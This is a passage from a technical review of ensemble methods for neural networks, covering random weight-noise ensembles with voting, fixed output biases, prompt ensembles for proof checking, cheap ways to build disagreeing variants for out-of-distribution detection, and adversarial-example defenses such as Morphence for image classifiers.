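2. Multiply ε by a small scale σ (0.001, 0.002 or 0.003) and add it to the weights, which gives a copy with the weights θ + σε.
3. Repeat this N times with new seeds, usually 5,000 times.
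4. Let every copy answer the same 200 questions from the task, and count its correct answers.
5. Keep the K best copies, usually 50.
6. For a new question, let each of these copies write an answer and return the most common one.

No step needs gradients, and the copies can run in parallel, exchanging only their scores. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that the method still uses a lot of computation. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 questions means generating a million answers, and every later question needs 50 answers instead of one.

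Gan and Isola reduced the computation needed to answer each question by training a single model on the 50 copies' answers. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights trained this way scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, close to the 76.4% the copies scored by voting. Like a model soup, however, the resulting model has no separate members whose answers could differ.

### How many copies improve

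The solution density is the probability that a noisy copy beats the base model by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the accuracy on some task. Gan and Isola measured the density for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using a noise scale of 0.005. The density increased with model size at every margin they tried. With a margin of zero, which also counts copies that only match the base model, it rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K. On Countdown, where the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers, it rose from 8% to 60%.

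The zero-margin figures are weak evidence that noise improves a model. If noise changed a few answers at random, for better as often as for worse, about half of all copies would match or beat the base model. The main difference between the small and large models may therefore be that noise does not damage the large ones. The rising density at a margin of five points is better evidence that some copies improve at the task as scored.

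Gan and Isola also asked whether the good copies are good at everything. They tested 500 copies on seven tasks, ranked the copies on each task, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. They call the resulting measure spectral discordance:

D = 1 − average correlation between two tasks

D is 0 if the same copies do best on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. If three tasks had pairwise correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, D would be 0.7. With seven tasks, D can reach 1.17 if copies that are good at one task tend to be bad at the others. In the Qwen2.5 family, D rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the copies of large models are specialists.

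D can be high even without specialists. If all copies are equally good and the noise only changes which borderline questions each one happens to get right, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated and D would be about 1. In a small model, noise that damages a copy probably lowers its scores on all tasks, which makes the rankings similar and keeps D low. D could therefore rise with model size simply because noise damages larger models less.

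A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where useful variety might come from. They trained small networks to continue curves, then added noise to their weights and tested the noisy copies on a straight line. When the network had been pretrained on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many ways, some better than the original. Adding noise to a network without pretraining produced no good copies. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued the line almost perfectly, so noise could not help. The noise seems to bring out alternatives that the network learned in pretraining, so it probably won't supply anything the network never learned.

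### What the vote gained

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct is a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. In Gan and Isola's tests, RandOpt raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 85.0% on Countdown and from 60.6% to 73.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Its accuracy barely changed on ROCStories (64.0% to 64.5%), where the task is to put five shuffled sentences in order. The largest gain was on Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy rose from 10.8% to 63.6%.

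With the same training computation, PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, brought OLMo to only about 69% on Countdown. But they were scored on one answer per question, while the random-noise method was scored on a vote over 50 answers. When Gan and Isola also used voting with the PPO and GRPO models, those models reached about 79%.

Part of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The program that marks GSM8K answers accepts a correct number only if it follows a particular marker. Gan and Isola separated formatting corrections from other corrections for a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights. The vote was right on 86.7% of the questions. This included 19.0% of all questions where the base model had found the right number but put it in the wrong format, and 12.3% where it had answered wrongly. On 0.7% of questions, the vote turned a right answer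 into a wrong one. Formatting therefore accounts for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers. These figures imply that the base model scored about 56% with this strict marking, against 79.8% in the main results, so the proportion may be different there.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the vote. If adding noise turns some copies into experts, the best copy should do well without a vote. Cendra and colleagues tested this on Countdown with a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. The base model solved 15.5% of the problems, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 copies solved 18.9%. A vote among the 20 best copies solved 50.1%.

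The researchers also tried to find better single copies with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide where to look next. One search found a copy that solved 34.5% of the problems, far above the average of 19.7% over all ten searches. But the vote of 20 copies from that search was only about two percentage points better than the vote from the next best search. These results are preliminary, and the search didn't find such a copy again. They suggest that having one unusually good member matters much less than having members whose mistakes partly differ.

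### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested how much of the noise they require. Noise in all weights raised OLMo's accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in only one of the model's blocks (the similar units that process a text in sequence) recovered much of the gain, whichever block they chose. In the first block, noise in a single component recovered at least 85% of the gain.

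They then left all the weights alone. Instead, they changed the logits, the scores from which a language model picks the next token. Adding 1 to a token's score makes the token e times (about 2.7 times) as likely relative to the others. For each ensemble member, Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for every token, multiplied it by a scale σ, and added it to the token's score:

score of token v for member i = score from the frozen model + σ × εᵢ(v)

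The member always picks the token with the highest total. Its random numbers stay the same at every step and for every question, so it has small, fixed preferences, such as for one connecting word over another. With σ = 2, a random number of 1 multiplies a token's probability by 7.4 relative to a token whose number is 0. The rest of the procedure follows RandOpt, which scores the candidates on 200 questions, keeps the best 50 and has them vote.

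In their main set-up, this fixed output bias raised OLMo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all weights with the same number of candidates. That set-up allowed longer answers than the original study did, so for a stricter comparison they used Gan and Isola's released code and data, with 5,000 candidates for both kinds of noise. The table gives OLMo's results from this comparison. The last column involves no selection of candidates: the unchanged model answers each question 50 times, choosing its tokens partly at random, and the most common answer is used.

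| Task | Base model, one answer | Noise in all weights | Fixed output bias | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
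| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, the two kinds of noise did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 comparisons. The output bias did significantly better in three, by 2.1 to 7.2 points, all on Countdown or GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models. It did significantly worse in the other three, by 0.7 to 2.8 points, on ordering sentences and classifying reactions.

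The count of 22 slightly overstates how well the two methods match. In three of these cases, all on USPTO, both ensembles scored 31.9%, the same as always naming the most common type of reaction. In others, the test was too small to rule out a real difference. For the smallest model on MATH-500, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points worse to 4.0 points better. Still, there is no sign that noise in the weights helps more on reasoning tasks.

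For OLMo, even repeated sampling comes within three points of weight noise on six of the seven tasks. Gan and Isola had also tested a vote over samples, but they reported only 66.8% on Countdown with this model, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%. The reason for the difference is unclear. Weight noise improves on the lower figure by 18 points but does not improve on the higher one.

Dufour and colleagues looked for local experts in image classification by adding noise to DINOv3, a vision model with 6.7 billion weights, and training a new final layer for each copy. If nearby weights produced better representations, the new layers should have been able to use them. On satellite images from unfamiliar regions, accuracy in the worst region rose only from 35.1% to 36.1%. Adding a random bias to the class scores, with the same selection and vote, raised it to 41.3%. A simple formula that corrects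 how often the model picks each class reached 38.8% without any random search, so much of the benefit came from rebalancing the classes.

### Why small noise acts through the scores

When a change to the weights is small enough, its effect on the token scores is nearly proportional to it:

scores with noise ≈ original scores + σJε

The matrix J contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each weight. Noise in any part of the network therefore shifts the scores, though its location affects the size and pattern of the shift. This may be why noise in one block achieves almost as much as noise in all of them.

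A small shift in token scores changes the model's choice only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If their scores are 5.0 and 4.9, shifting one relative to the other by 0.2 can reverse their order, but if they are 5.0 and 1.0 it can't. One changed token can still lead to a different result, because the model continues from that token and may set up a different equation.

Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on OLMo with fixed texts from Countdown. At positions where the noise changed the highest-scoring token, they counted how often the formula predicted the same new token. It did so in 89.7% of cases at a noise scale of 0.001, which they used for their weight-noise ensembles. The rate fell to 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004. The approximation therefore works well at the lower end of the range that RandOpt uses, but is less reliable for the measurements of solution density,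 which Gan and Isola made at 0.005.

The approximation alone doesn't refute the idea of local experts. Any small change to the weights, including useful fine-tuning, acts through the scores. J depends on the input text, so noise in the weights could shift the scores one way in an algebra problem and another way in a chemistry question. A fixed output bias can't do this because it adds the same numbers everywhere. The better argument against local experts is that this bias works just as well as weight noise.

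Dufour and colleagues claim only that the gains don't depend on useful structure around pretrained weights, not that no such structure exists. Their language models had at most seven billion weights. Solution density was even higher in models with 32 billion, so larger models could give different results.

### What voting and selection add

Noisy copies drawn at random answer a question in different ways, each with some probability. As members are added, the vote settles on the answer with the highest probability, whether it is right or wrong. Dufour and colleagues derive how quickly this happens. If there are A possible answers and the most frequent one leads the next by γ, a vote of K random members returns it with a probability of at least

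1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

With 50 members, ten possible answers and a lead of 50 percentage points, this is 98.3%. The same formula applies to repeated sampling.

Voting removes the model's occasional mistakes but makes its most common ones consistent. If each member gives the right answer 35% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various other wrong answers 20% of the time, a large ensemble will almost always choose that particular wrong answer, and so will be right less often than a single member.

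Fixed preferences can also create shared failures. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which the right answer needs token A at one step and token B at a later one, and the model gives the right token a probability of about 60% and the other about 40% each time. With fresh randomness at every step, it writes A and then B 36% of the time, more often than any other combination. With a fixed bias, members that strongly favour A pick it at both steps, and members that strongly favour B pick B at both. The right answer then comes up only 20% of the time, while AA and BB each come up 40% of the time, so the vote picks a wrong answer. The fixed bias helps if the right answer is A at both steps and A is the more probable token each time.

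Fixed preferences also make it possible to select the best noisy copies, because a copy that did well on the 200 test questions will have the same noise on the next question. With ordinary sampling, each answer comes from new random choices, so there is nothing to select.

Selection matters most when the model is weak. On Countdown, in the comparison with the original code, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored 12.5% with a single answer and 24.9% with repeated sampling. Selected copies with noisy weights reached 33.2%, and selected output biases reached 40.4%. On the programming task, repeated sampling lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 27.0% to 11.8%. A weak model often makes mistakes when it chooses tokens at random, and selection removes the candidates that regularly make them.

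Part of this gap is probably due to the sampling settings. In the set-up with longer answers, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on Countdown when its sampling was much less random, close to the 37.4% for weight noise. Gaussian noise also picks unlikely tokens less often than ordinary sampling does. With a noise standard deviation of 1, a token whose logit is 6 below the highest is picked about once in 90,000 choices, compared with about once in 1,400 for sampling with a similar amount of randomness. Testing a vote among unselected output biases would show more clearly what selection contributes.

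For strong models, selection may add very little. With OLMo on Countdown, the best single copy with noisy weights gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. Much of the 11-point gain was probably luck. If 1,000 equally good copies had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, within the range that Dufour and colleagues measured, the best would score nearly 10 points above average by chance. On 200 new problems, the selected copies they sampled averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the base model 67.7%.

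Cendra and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their guided searches on GSM8K. Accuracy on new questions rose until the selection score reached about 80%, then stayed at about 68% while the selection score rose to 88%. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the accuracy of their best run from 71.0% to 73.5%.

The selected noise vectors also have nothing visible in common. Dufour and colleagues found that they point in unrelated directions, as random ones do. A model halfway between two selected copies was as accurate as the copies themselves, as in a shared basin, but this was equally true of random copies. Averaging the weights of 50 members gave only 68.4% on Countdown. This is expected, because the average of 50 unrelated noise vectors is only about a seventh as large as one of them, so the averaged model is almost the same as the base model.

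### Whether noisy copies make different mistakes

On Countdown, single noisy copies of OLMo solve about 70% of the problems and a vote among 50 copies solves more than 90%, so many of the copies' errors must differ. But repeated sampling from the unchanged model produces the same improvement, so the result doesn't show that noise in the weights removes errors the base model makes consistently. An ensemble would have to correct those errors to prevent shared failures.

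Neither Gan and Isola nor Dufour and colleagues tested this. Spectral discordance compares a copy's ranks on different tasks, not two copies' answers to the same question. Comparing accuracies can't settle it either, since two ensembles that each solve 92% of the problems may fail on the same 8% or on different ones. The 12.3% of GSM8K questions that RandOpt newly solved are better evidence, but the base model had only one attempt at each and might have solved many of them on another attempt.

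A direct test would use the questions that the base model gets wrong in most of 50 samples. It would measure how often noisy copies answer these questions correctly and how often two copies give the same wrong answer, then compare both rates with those for samples from the base model. If noise in the weights produces different ensemble members, the noisy copies should be correct more often and give the same wrong answer less often.

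There is some indirect evidence against the idea that noise in the weights brings out abilities that a fixed output bias can't. Dufour and colleagues gave ensemble members both, and in nine of twelve combinations of model and task, the result was no better than with the more successful of the two alone. If the idea were right, we would expect using both to help more often. The test is weak, however, because the two changes can interfere within a single member, and pooling the votes of two separate ensembles might work better.

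### Different prompts for one model

A prompt can change a model's behaviour more purposefully than random noise can. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Smaller open models often accepted flawed proofs, sometimes repeating the faulty step as if it were valid and sometimes supplying a missing argument without mentioning the gap.

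The researchers used a coding agent to search for prompts that would expose these errors. Twelve prompts together led GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to identify nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single prompt exposed 108. One of the twelve is an instruction to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs, so the model's tendency to fill gaps helps reveal errors. This is more direct evidence about shared failures than either noise study provides, because it shows that a model can miss an error under one prompt and find it under another.

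Prompts that push the model so hard to find errors also make it reject many correct proofs, up to 37%. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that works well with voting. The resulting ensemble calls the model 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if the model accepts it in at least eight of the calls.

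Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. For Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion weights, balanced accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% with the best ordinary prompt to 85.2%. The share of proofs that got the same verdict in three separate runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

A vote over 12 repeats of the best single prompt did worse on both measures for both models, even though the researchers afterwards chose the number of votes needed for acceptance to suit it. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt hardly helped.

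Repeating the same call gives an unstable verdict when the model is unsure. Suppose an ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of 12 identical calls accept it, and each call does so with a probability of two thirds. On average eight calls accept, but the count varies so much that the ensemble accepts the proof in only 63% of runs. Now suppose the calls use different prompts, eight of which nearly always accept the proof and four of which nearly always reject it. The average is again eight, but the verdict hardly ever changes. A stable verdict can still be wrong, and to block a flawed proof, at least five of the 12 prompts must notice the error.

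Naik and colleagues attribute the advantage to less correlated votes, but they don't report the correlations. The search had also improved the set of prompts over 30 rounds, so some of the gain may come from better prompts rather than their variety. Different prompts don't remove every error a model tends to make. On the largest set of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still accepted 14% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, accepted 5%.

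## Variants made to agree on known data and differ elsewhere

Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every one of a camel shows sand. A network that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the ground do equally well on these photographs but disagree about a cow on a beach. Adding noise to the weights changes a network's behaviour everywhere, including where the training data determine the answer. Other methods keep behaviour on known data fixed and let it vary on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used for training or tuning.

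The Rashomon set is the collection of models that do about as well as a reference model. It contains every model f for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For a neural network, the set is far too large to list, so researchers look for samples from it. Two models in the set can disagree even on known data, as long as each is right about equally often.

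### Changing one layer and repairing the next

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, sets a stricter condition, under which every variant should reproduce the original network's outputs on known data. The method, Perturb-and-Correct (P&C), makes each member from one finished network:

1. Add a random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Run a set of training examples, called calibration inputs, through the original layer and the changed one.
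3. Refit the next layer so that it computes nearly the same results from the changed outputs as it did from the original ones.
4. Leave all other weights as they were.

The next layer is affine, which means that it multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a list of numbers b. If h(x) is the hidden layer's original output and h̃(x) the changed one, step 3 looks for the W′ and b′ that minimise

Σ ‖W′h̃(x) + b′ − (Wh(x) + b)‖² + λ(‖W′ − W‖² + ‖b′ − b‖²)

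The sum runs over the calibration inputs, and the term with λ keeps the new weights close to the old ones. This is a regression problem with a direct solution, so the repair needs no gradient training. It also needs no labels, because the target is what the original network computed. The members therefore keep the original network's mistakes on familiar inputs by design.

A small network shows why the members can still differ on other inputs. Suppose its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the calibration data. The hidden layer computes h = x₁, and the next layer outputs 2h. In one member, the random change turns h into x₁ + 0.5x₂. This equals 1.5x₁ on the calibration data, so the repair lowers the next weight from 2 to 4/3, and the output is again 2x₁. In a second member, h becomes x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the repair raises the next weight to 4. When the inputs are unequal, the outputs can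 differ. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the original network outputs 2, the first member 4 and the second −4.

The repair fails on this input because it relied on x₁ and x₂ being equal. If both are 100, the two members output 200, just like the original, even if no calibration input was larger than 1, so an input can be far from the known data without causing disagreement.

Quint derives an exact expression for what the repair leaves over at an input x:

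remaining change = Θ × [Δ(x) − Σ αᵢ(x)Δ(xᵢ)]

Δ(x) is the change in the hidden layer's output at x, and Δ(xᵢ) is the change at calibration input i. Θ contains the next layer's original weights. The coefficients αᵢ(x) come from the regression, which approximates x as a mixture of calibration inputs. If the same mixture of the changes Δ(xᵢ) equals Δ(x), the bracket is zero and the members agree. Quint also proves an upper limit on the remaining change, and this limit is higher when the calibration inputs cover x poorly. As the example with 100 shows, poor coverage allows disagreement but does not guarantee it.

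### Tests on robots, images and text

In the first test, small networks predicted the result of each action taken by 11 simulated robots. Quint trained the networks on the movements of expert controllers and used random actions as the unfamiliar inputs. The P&C ensembles had 50 members, while the conventional ensembles had five independently trained networks.

AUROC measures detection as the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. P&C had the highest AUROC of six methods on nine of the 11 robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its AUROC was 97.9%, compared with 90.3% for the independently trained networks, but its error on familiar movements was about 31% higher than theirs. Across all the robots, the two methods ranked about equally on familiar movements.

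For a humanoid robot, P&C reached 83.7% in the main comparison but only 34.3% in a separate series of runs with a different protocol. The lower score is worse than guessing, so in those runs the ensemble was usually more certain about random actions than about expert ones.

P&C also had the lowest loss on random actions for eight robots, but its predictions were not necessarily closer to the truth. These networks predict a mean and a variance, and an error raises the loss more when the predicted variance is small. If the predicted mean is off by 3, the loss is 5.4 with a predicted variance of 1, but only 2.5 with a predicted variance of 9.

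On CIFAR-10, P&C detected unfamiliar images slightly better than five independently trained networks did. Its AUROC was 91.6% against their 91.1% on photographs of other kinds of object, and 95.1% against 94.6% on less similar images, such as handwritten digits and textures. But the P&C ensemble misclassified 4.4% of ordinary test images, compared with 3.4% for the independent networks and 4.3% for the single network it came from. Doubling the size of the random change from its best setting cut accuracy to about 35%.

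For ImageNet, Quint used a pretrained vision transformer with 86.6 million weights and had no independently trained ensemble to compare it with. The random change was twice as large overall as the weights it altered, but accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 80.8%. On the harder unfamiliar images, AUROC was 76.5%, compared with 72.5% for the same changes without the repair and 73.5% for the single model's confidence.

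A method that needs no ensemble did even better, with 78.8%. It measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the known classes. Quint found that this distance best separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones in directions where familiar images hardly vary, and the P&C members differ little in those directions.

The repair also kept accuracy at 92.5% in DistilBERT, a small language model used here to sort bank customers' questions by topic, but it did not improve detection. On the questions most like the known ones, its AUROC was 90.7%, compared with 92.9% for a simple score computed from the single model.

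P&C's clearest advantage is that its members take little time to make. Training the CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds, and making 50 members from it took at most about 100 more. Quint compares this with 50 independent training runs, which would take about 400,500 seconds. The conventional ensemble in the accuracy test had only five networks, so the fairer ratio is about five to one. But running 50 full members takes about ten times the computation of running five. Members can share this work if the changed layer is near the end of the network. With the vision transformer, 20 members processed 98 images a second, compared with 100 for the single model.

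### Searching for variants that disagree

P&C leaves it to chance how its members will differ. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, instead search for variants that disagree with a reference network and stay about as accurate. They insert layers that scale and shift the network's internal features:

new feature = γ × old feature + β

A short list of numbers, z, determines every γ and β in the network through fixed random matrices. When z is all zeros, γ is 1 and β is 0, so the network is unchanged. Other values of z give variants with γ between 0 and 2 and β between −1 and 1. The original weights stay frozen, and the search adjusts only the 2 to 64 numbers in z.

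The search uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of lists from a bell curve, scores the resulting variants, then moves and reshapes the curve towards the best ones and draws again. The score of a variant is

disagreement × e^(−Δ²/2ε²)

Disagreement is the average of how often the variant's answer differs from the reference network's and how much its probabilities differ. Δ is the relative change in the training loss. With ε = 0.05, a variant with a disagreement of 0.10 and a 5% higher loss scores 0.061. This is higher than the score for a disagreement of 0.04 with no extra loss (0.040) or a disagreement of 0.20 with a 10% higher loss (0.027). Afterwards, the researchers keep only the variants that stay within the tolerance on separate validation images.

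The three reference networks correctly classified 98% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 91% of chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and 75% of CIFAR-10 test images. With ε = 0.05 and two numbers in z, the most deviant variant gave a different answer from the reference on roughly 0.6% of the digits and 9% of the X-rays and CIFAR-10 images, judging by the paper's plots.

A disagreement of 9% is small for CIFAR-10 networks that are wrong on 25% of the images. By the calculation used earlier for fine-tuned classifiers, two such networks must both be wrong on at least 20.5% of the images, or about four fifths of the reference network's errors. The minimum is higher if the variant is less accurate than the reference. For the X-rays, the same calculation gives a minimum of half the reference network's errors.

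Retraining from new seeds produced more varied sets than DIVERSE in most comparisons, but it was much slower. Training 162 CIFAR-10 networks took more than three hours, while DIVERSE generated as many candidates in just over two minutes. Sampling with dropout, which randomly disturbs a network's units, was slightly faster than DIVERSE but gave less variety on CIFAR-10. These comparisons somewhat favour DIVERSE because Eerlings and colleagues chose its settings using the same diversity measures they reported.

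A longer z did not help with the two larger networks. When z had 16 or more numbers, the search found no variant within the tolerance. Eerlings and colleagues measured disagreement on ordinary test images and did not report how accurate a vote among the variants would be.

### Heads trained to disagree on altered images

Diversity penalties during pretraining brought little benefit, partly because they rewarded disagreement on the same data that the models had to predict correctly. Agree-disagree training rewards disagreement on separate data instead. D-BAT, an early method of this kind by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains models to fit the labelled data and to disagree with one another on unlabelled out-of-distribution data. DivDis, from about the same time, puts several heads on one network and makes their predictions as independent as possible on unlabelled data from a new setting. A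 few labels from that setting are then used to choose a head.

Both methods need examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) make substitutes by blurring the training images. They chose blur because five independently trained networks disagreed more on strongly blurred images than on rotated, darkened or otherwise altered ones.

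Their networks classify satellite images by land use. They are spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values, which can save energy on suitable hardware. The researchers froze a trained network, replaced its final layer with five small heads, and trained the heads to minimise

average loss on clean images − 0.3 × disagreement on blurred images

Disagreement is the same Jensen–Shannon divergence that POETS used to measure diversity, but without the normalisation. About 30% of the images in each batch are blurred, and their labels are not used in training. The five heads increase the number of weights by only 4%, and each image passes through the frozen network once.

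The errors in the next table are on familiar satellite images. AUROC measures how well low confidence in the averaged prediction distinguishes a different collection of aerial photographs from those images.

| Network and ensemble | Errors on familiar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spikformer, single network | 2.42% | 89.5% |
| Spikformer, five heads on one network | 2.44% | 94.8% |
| Spikformer, five independent networks | 1.56% | 94.8% |
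| ResNet19, single network | 1.92% | 89.0% |
| ResNet19, five heads on one network | 1.92% | 89.9% |
| ResNet19, five independent networks | 1.44% | 91.8% |

With Spikformer, a spiking transformer, the heads detected unfamiliar images as well as five complete networks did. With the convolutional ResNet19, the heads improved detection only about a third as much as five complete networks did. The heads did not make fewer errors on familiar images than the single network in either case.

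The table doesn't separate the effect of the reward for disagreement from that of having five new heads, which may also help. Anumasa and colleagues tested the effect of the reward with three Spikformer networks, each with five heads. AUROC was 97.1% with the reward and 95.1% without it. For ResNet19, the figures were 92.1% and 91.3%.

### Better detection or fewer errors

Computers can store weights in fewer bits by allowing only a limited set of values. Nam and Lee round each weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A weight 30% of the way from one allowed value to the next goes up 30% of the time, so the average over many copies is the original weight. Random rounding slightly reduced errors on familiar images, although no step makes the copies agree.

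In one experiment, four pretrained vision transformers were each copied ten times, with the weights rounded to four bits. Ten copies need 40 bits per weight, compared with 32 for the original at full precision. For the largest model, with 307 million weights, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 16.5% to 16.0%, and for the next largest it fell from 18.2% to 17.5%. The two smaller models got worse, and the error rate of the smallest, with six million weights, rose from 24.3% to 29.8%. Rounding made the copies of the small models differ far more, but it also damaged them.

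The detection tests mostly cannot show a reduction in errors on unfamiliar images. A network that can only choose among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships and frogs, cannot label a handwritten digit correctly. Every ensemble member will therefore be wrong, and the best result is a warning to ignore the answer.

The robot test differs because every action has a true outcome. Quint measured how closely the ranking of predictions by stated uncertainty matched their ranking by actual error. On random actions, P&C had the highest correlation for seven of the 11 robots, and independent networks had the highest for the other four. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the correlation was 0.85 with P&C and 0.10 with independent networks. For Reacher, a robot arm, it was 0.70 with P&C and 0.85 with independent networks. So disagreement can help pick out the predictions that are probably furthest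 off, but it does not correct them.

In the tiny network above, the members output 4 and −4 for the unfamiliar input. If the true rule is 2x₂, the right answer is 8, so both members and the original network are wrong. Averaging the members gives 0, which is further from 8 than the original output of 2. Similarly, if five heads give five different answers, at least four are wrong and a majority vote has no winner. DivDis can do better in such cases because it uses labels from the new setting to choose a head, but only if one of the heads has learned the right rule.

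## Classifiers trained not to share the same adversarial weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. A classifier that recognises a photograph of a ship may call the altered photograph a dog. The unfamiliar images and robot movements in the earlier tests were not designed to cause errors.

Attackers often find such changes using the gradient of the loss, which is also used to train networks. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and after each one it cuts back any pixel that has moved by more than a limit, ε. On CIFAR-10, with pixel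 values between 0 and 1, researchers often set ε to about 0.03, which is 8 of 255 brightness steps.

A white-box attack like this requires the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can build the input against a different model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the input also fools the target.

Whether an ensemble gives any protection depends largely on how often attacks transfer between its members. Suppose three members vote and an attacker builds an input that fools one of them. The vote is certain to be right only if the other two both answer correctly. If the input fools each of those two independently, the chance that both answer correctly is about 90% when the transfer rate is 5%, but only about 12% when it is 65%.

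### A pool of models that keeps changing

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, made image classifiers from one base model and replaced them regularly, so that an attacker never had a fixed target. Song and colleagues had already combined perturbed and retrained copies of one network by majority vote in *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Morphence works like this:

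1. Add random noise to all the weights of the base model, separately for each member.
2. Retrain each member on its own altered version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones. If its accuracy stays too far below the base model's, start again with less noise.
3. Train some of the members further on adversarial examples with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training.
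4. For each new input, return the answer of the most confident member.
5. After a set number of queries, replace the whole pool with a new one made in the same way.

The tests used pools of ten classifiers and replaced each pool after 1,000 queries. Each MNIST pool had five classifiers with adversarial training, and each CIFAR-10 pool had eight. The next table gives accuracy on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. The C&W attack looks for the smallest change to an input that causes an error, and the SPSA attack needs only the answers to repeated queries.

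| Images and attack | Base model | One model with adversarial training | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Digits, FGSM | 10.0% | 42.4% | 71.4% |
| Digits, C&W | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| Digits, SPSA | 29.0% | 59.4% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 83.6% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 20.0% | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 1.3% | 1.3% | 44.5% |
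| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 60.9% |

The pool lost little accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on digits and rose by one point on CIFAR-10. When nine of the ten members had adversarial training, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by one point. Adversarial training lowered a single model's CIFAR-10 accuracy by eight points.

The results against C&W look much better than they are. Amich and Eshete tested the pool on FGSM and C&W examples built against the base model, whereas they apparently tested each single model on examples built against that model itself. C&W changes an image just enough to fool its target, so the changed image often fails to fool other models. When the researchers built C&W examples for digits against a substitute model, even the undefended base model classified 97.0% of them correctly.

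The FGSM rows are more informative for variants of a public model, because anyone can download the base and build attacks against it. On CIFAR-10, such attacks cut the pool's accuracy from 85% to 36%, although the attacker had never seen the pool.

### Transfer between Morphence members

Amich and Eshete also measured how often an example that fooled one member fooled another, averaged over all pairs. They used pools of four without adversarial training, to isolate the effect of retraining on altered images:

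| Retraining data | Digits, FGSM | Digits, SPSA | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images for every member | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
| Differently altered images | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Altering the images lowered transfer by 6 to 12 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 more than three quarters of the examples still transferred. Adding more noise to the weights generally reduced transfer further, until retraining could no longer restore a member's accuracy.

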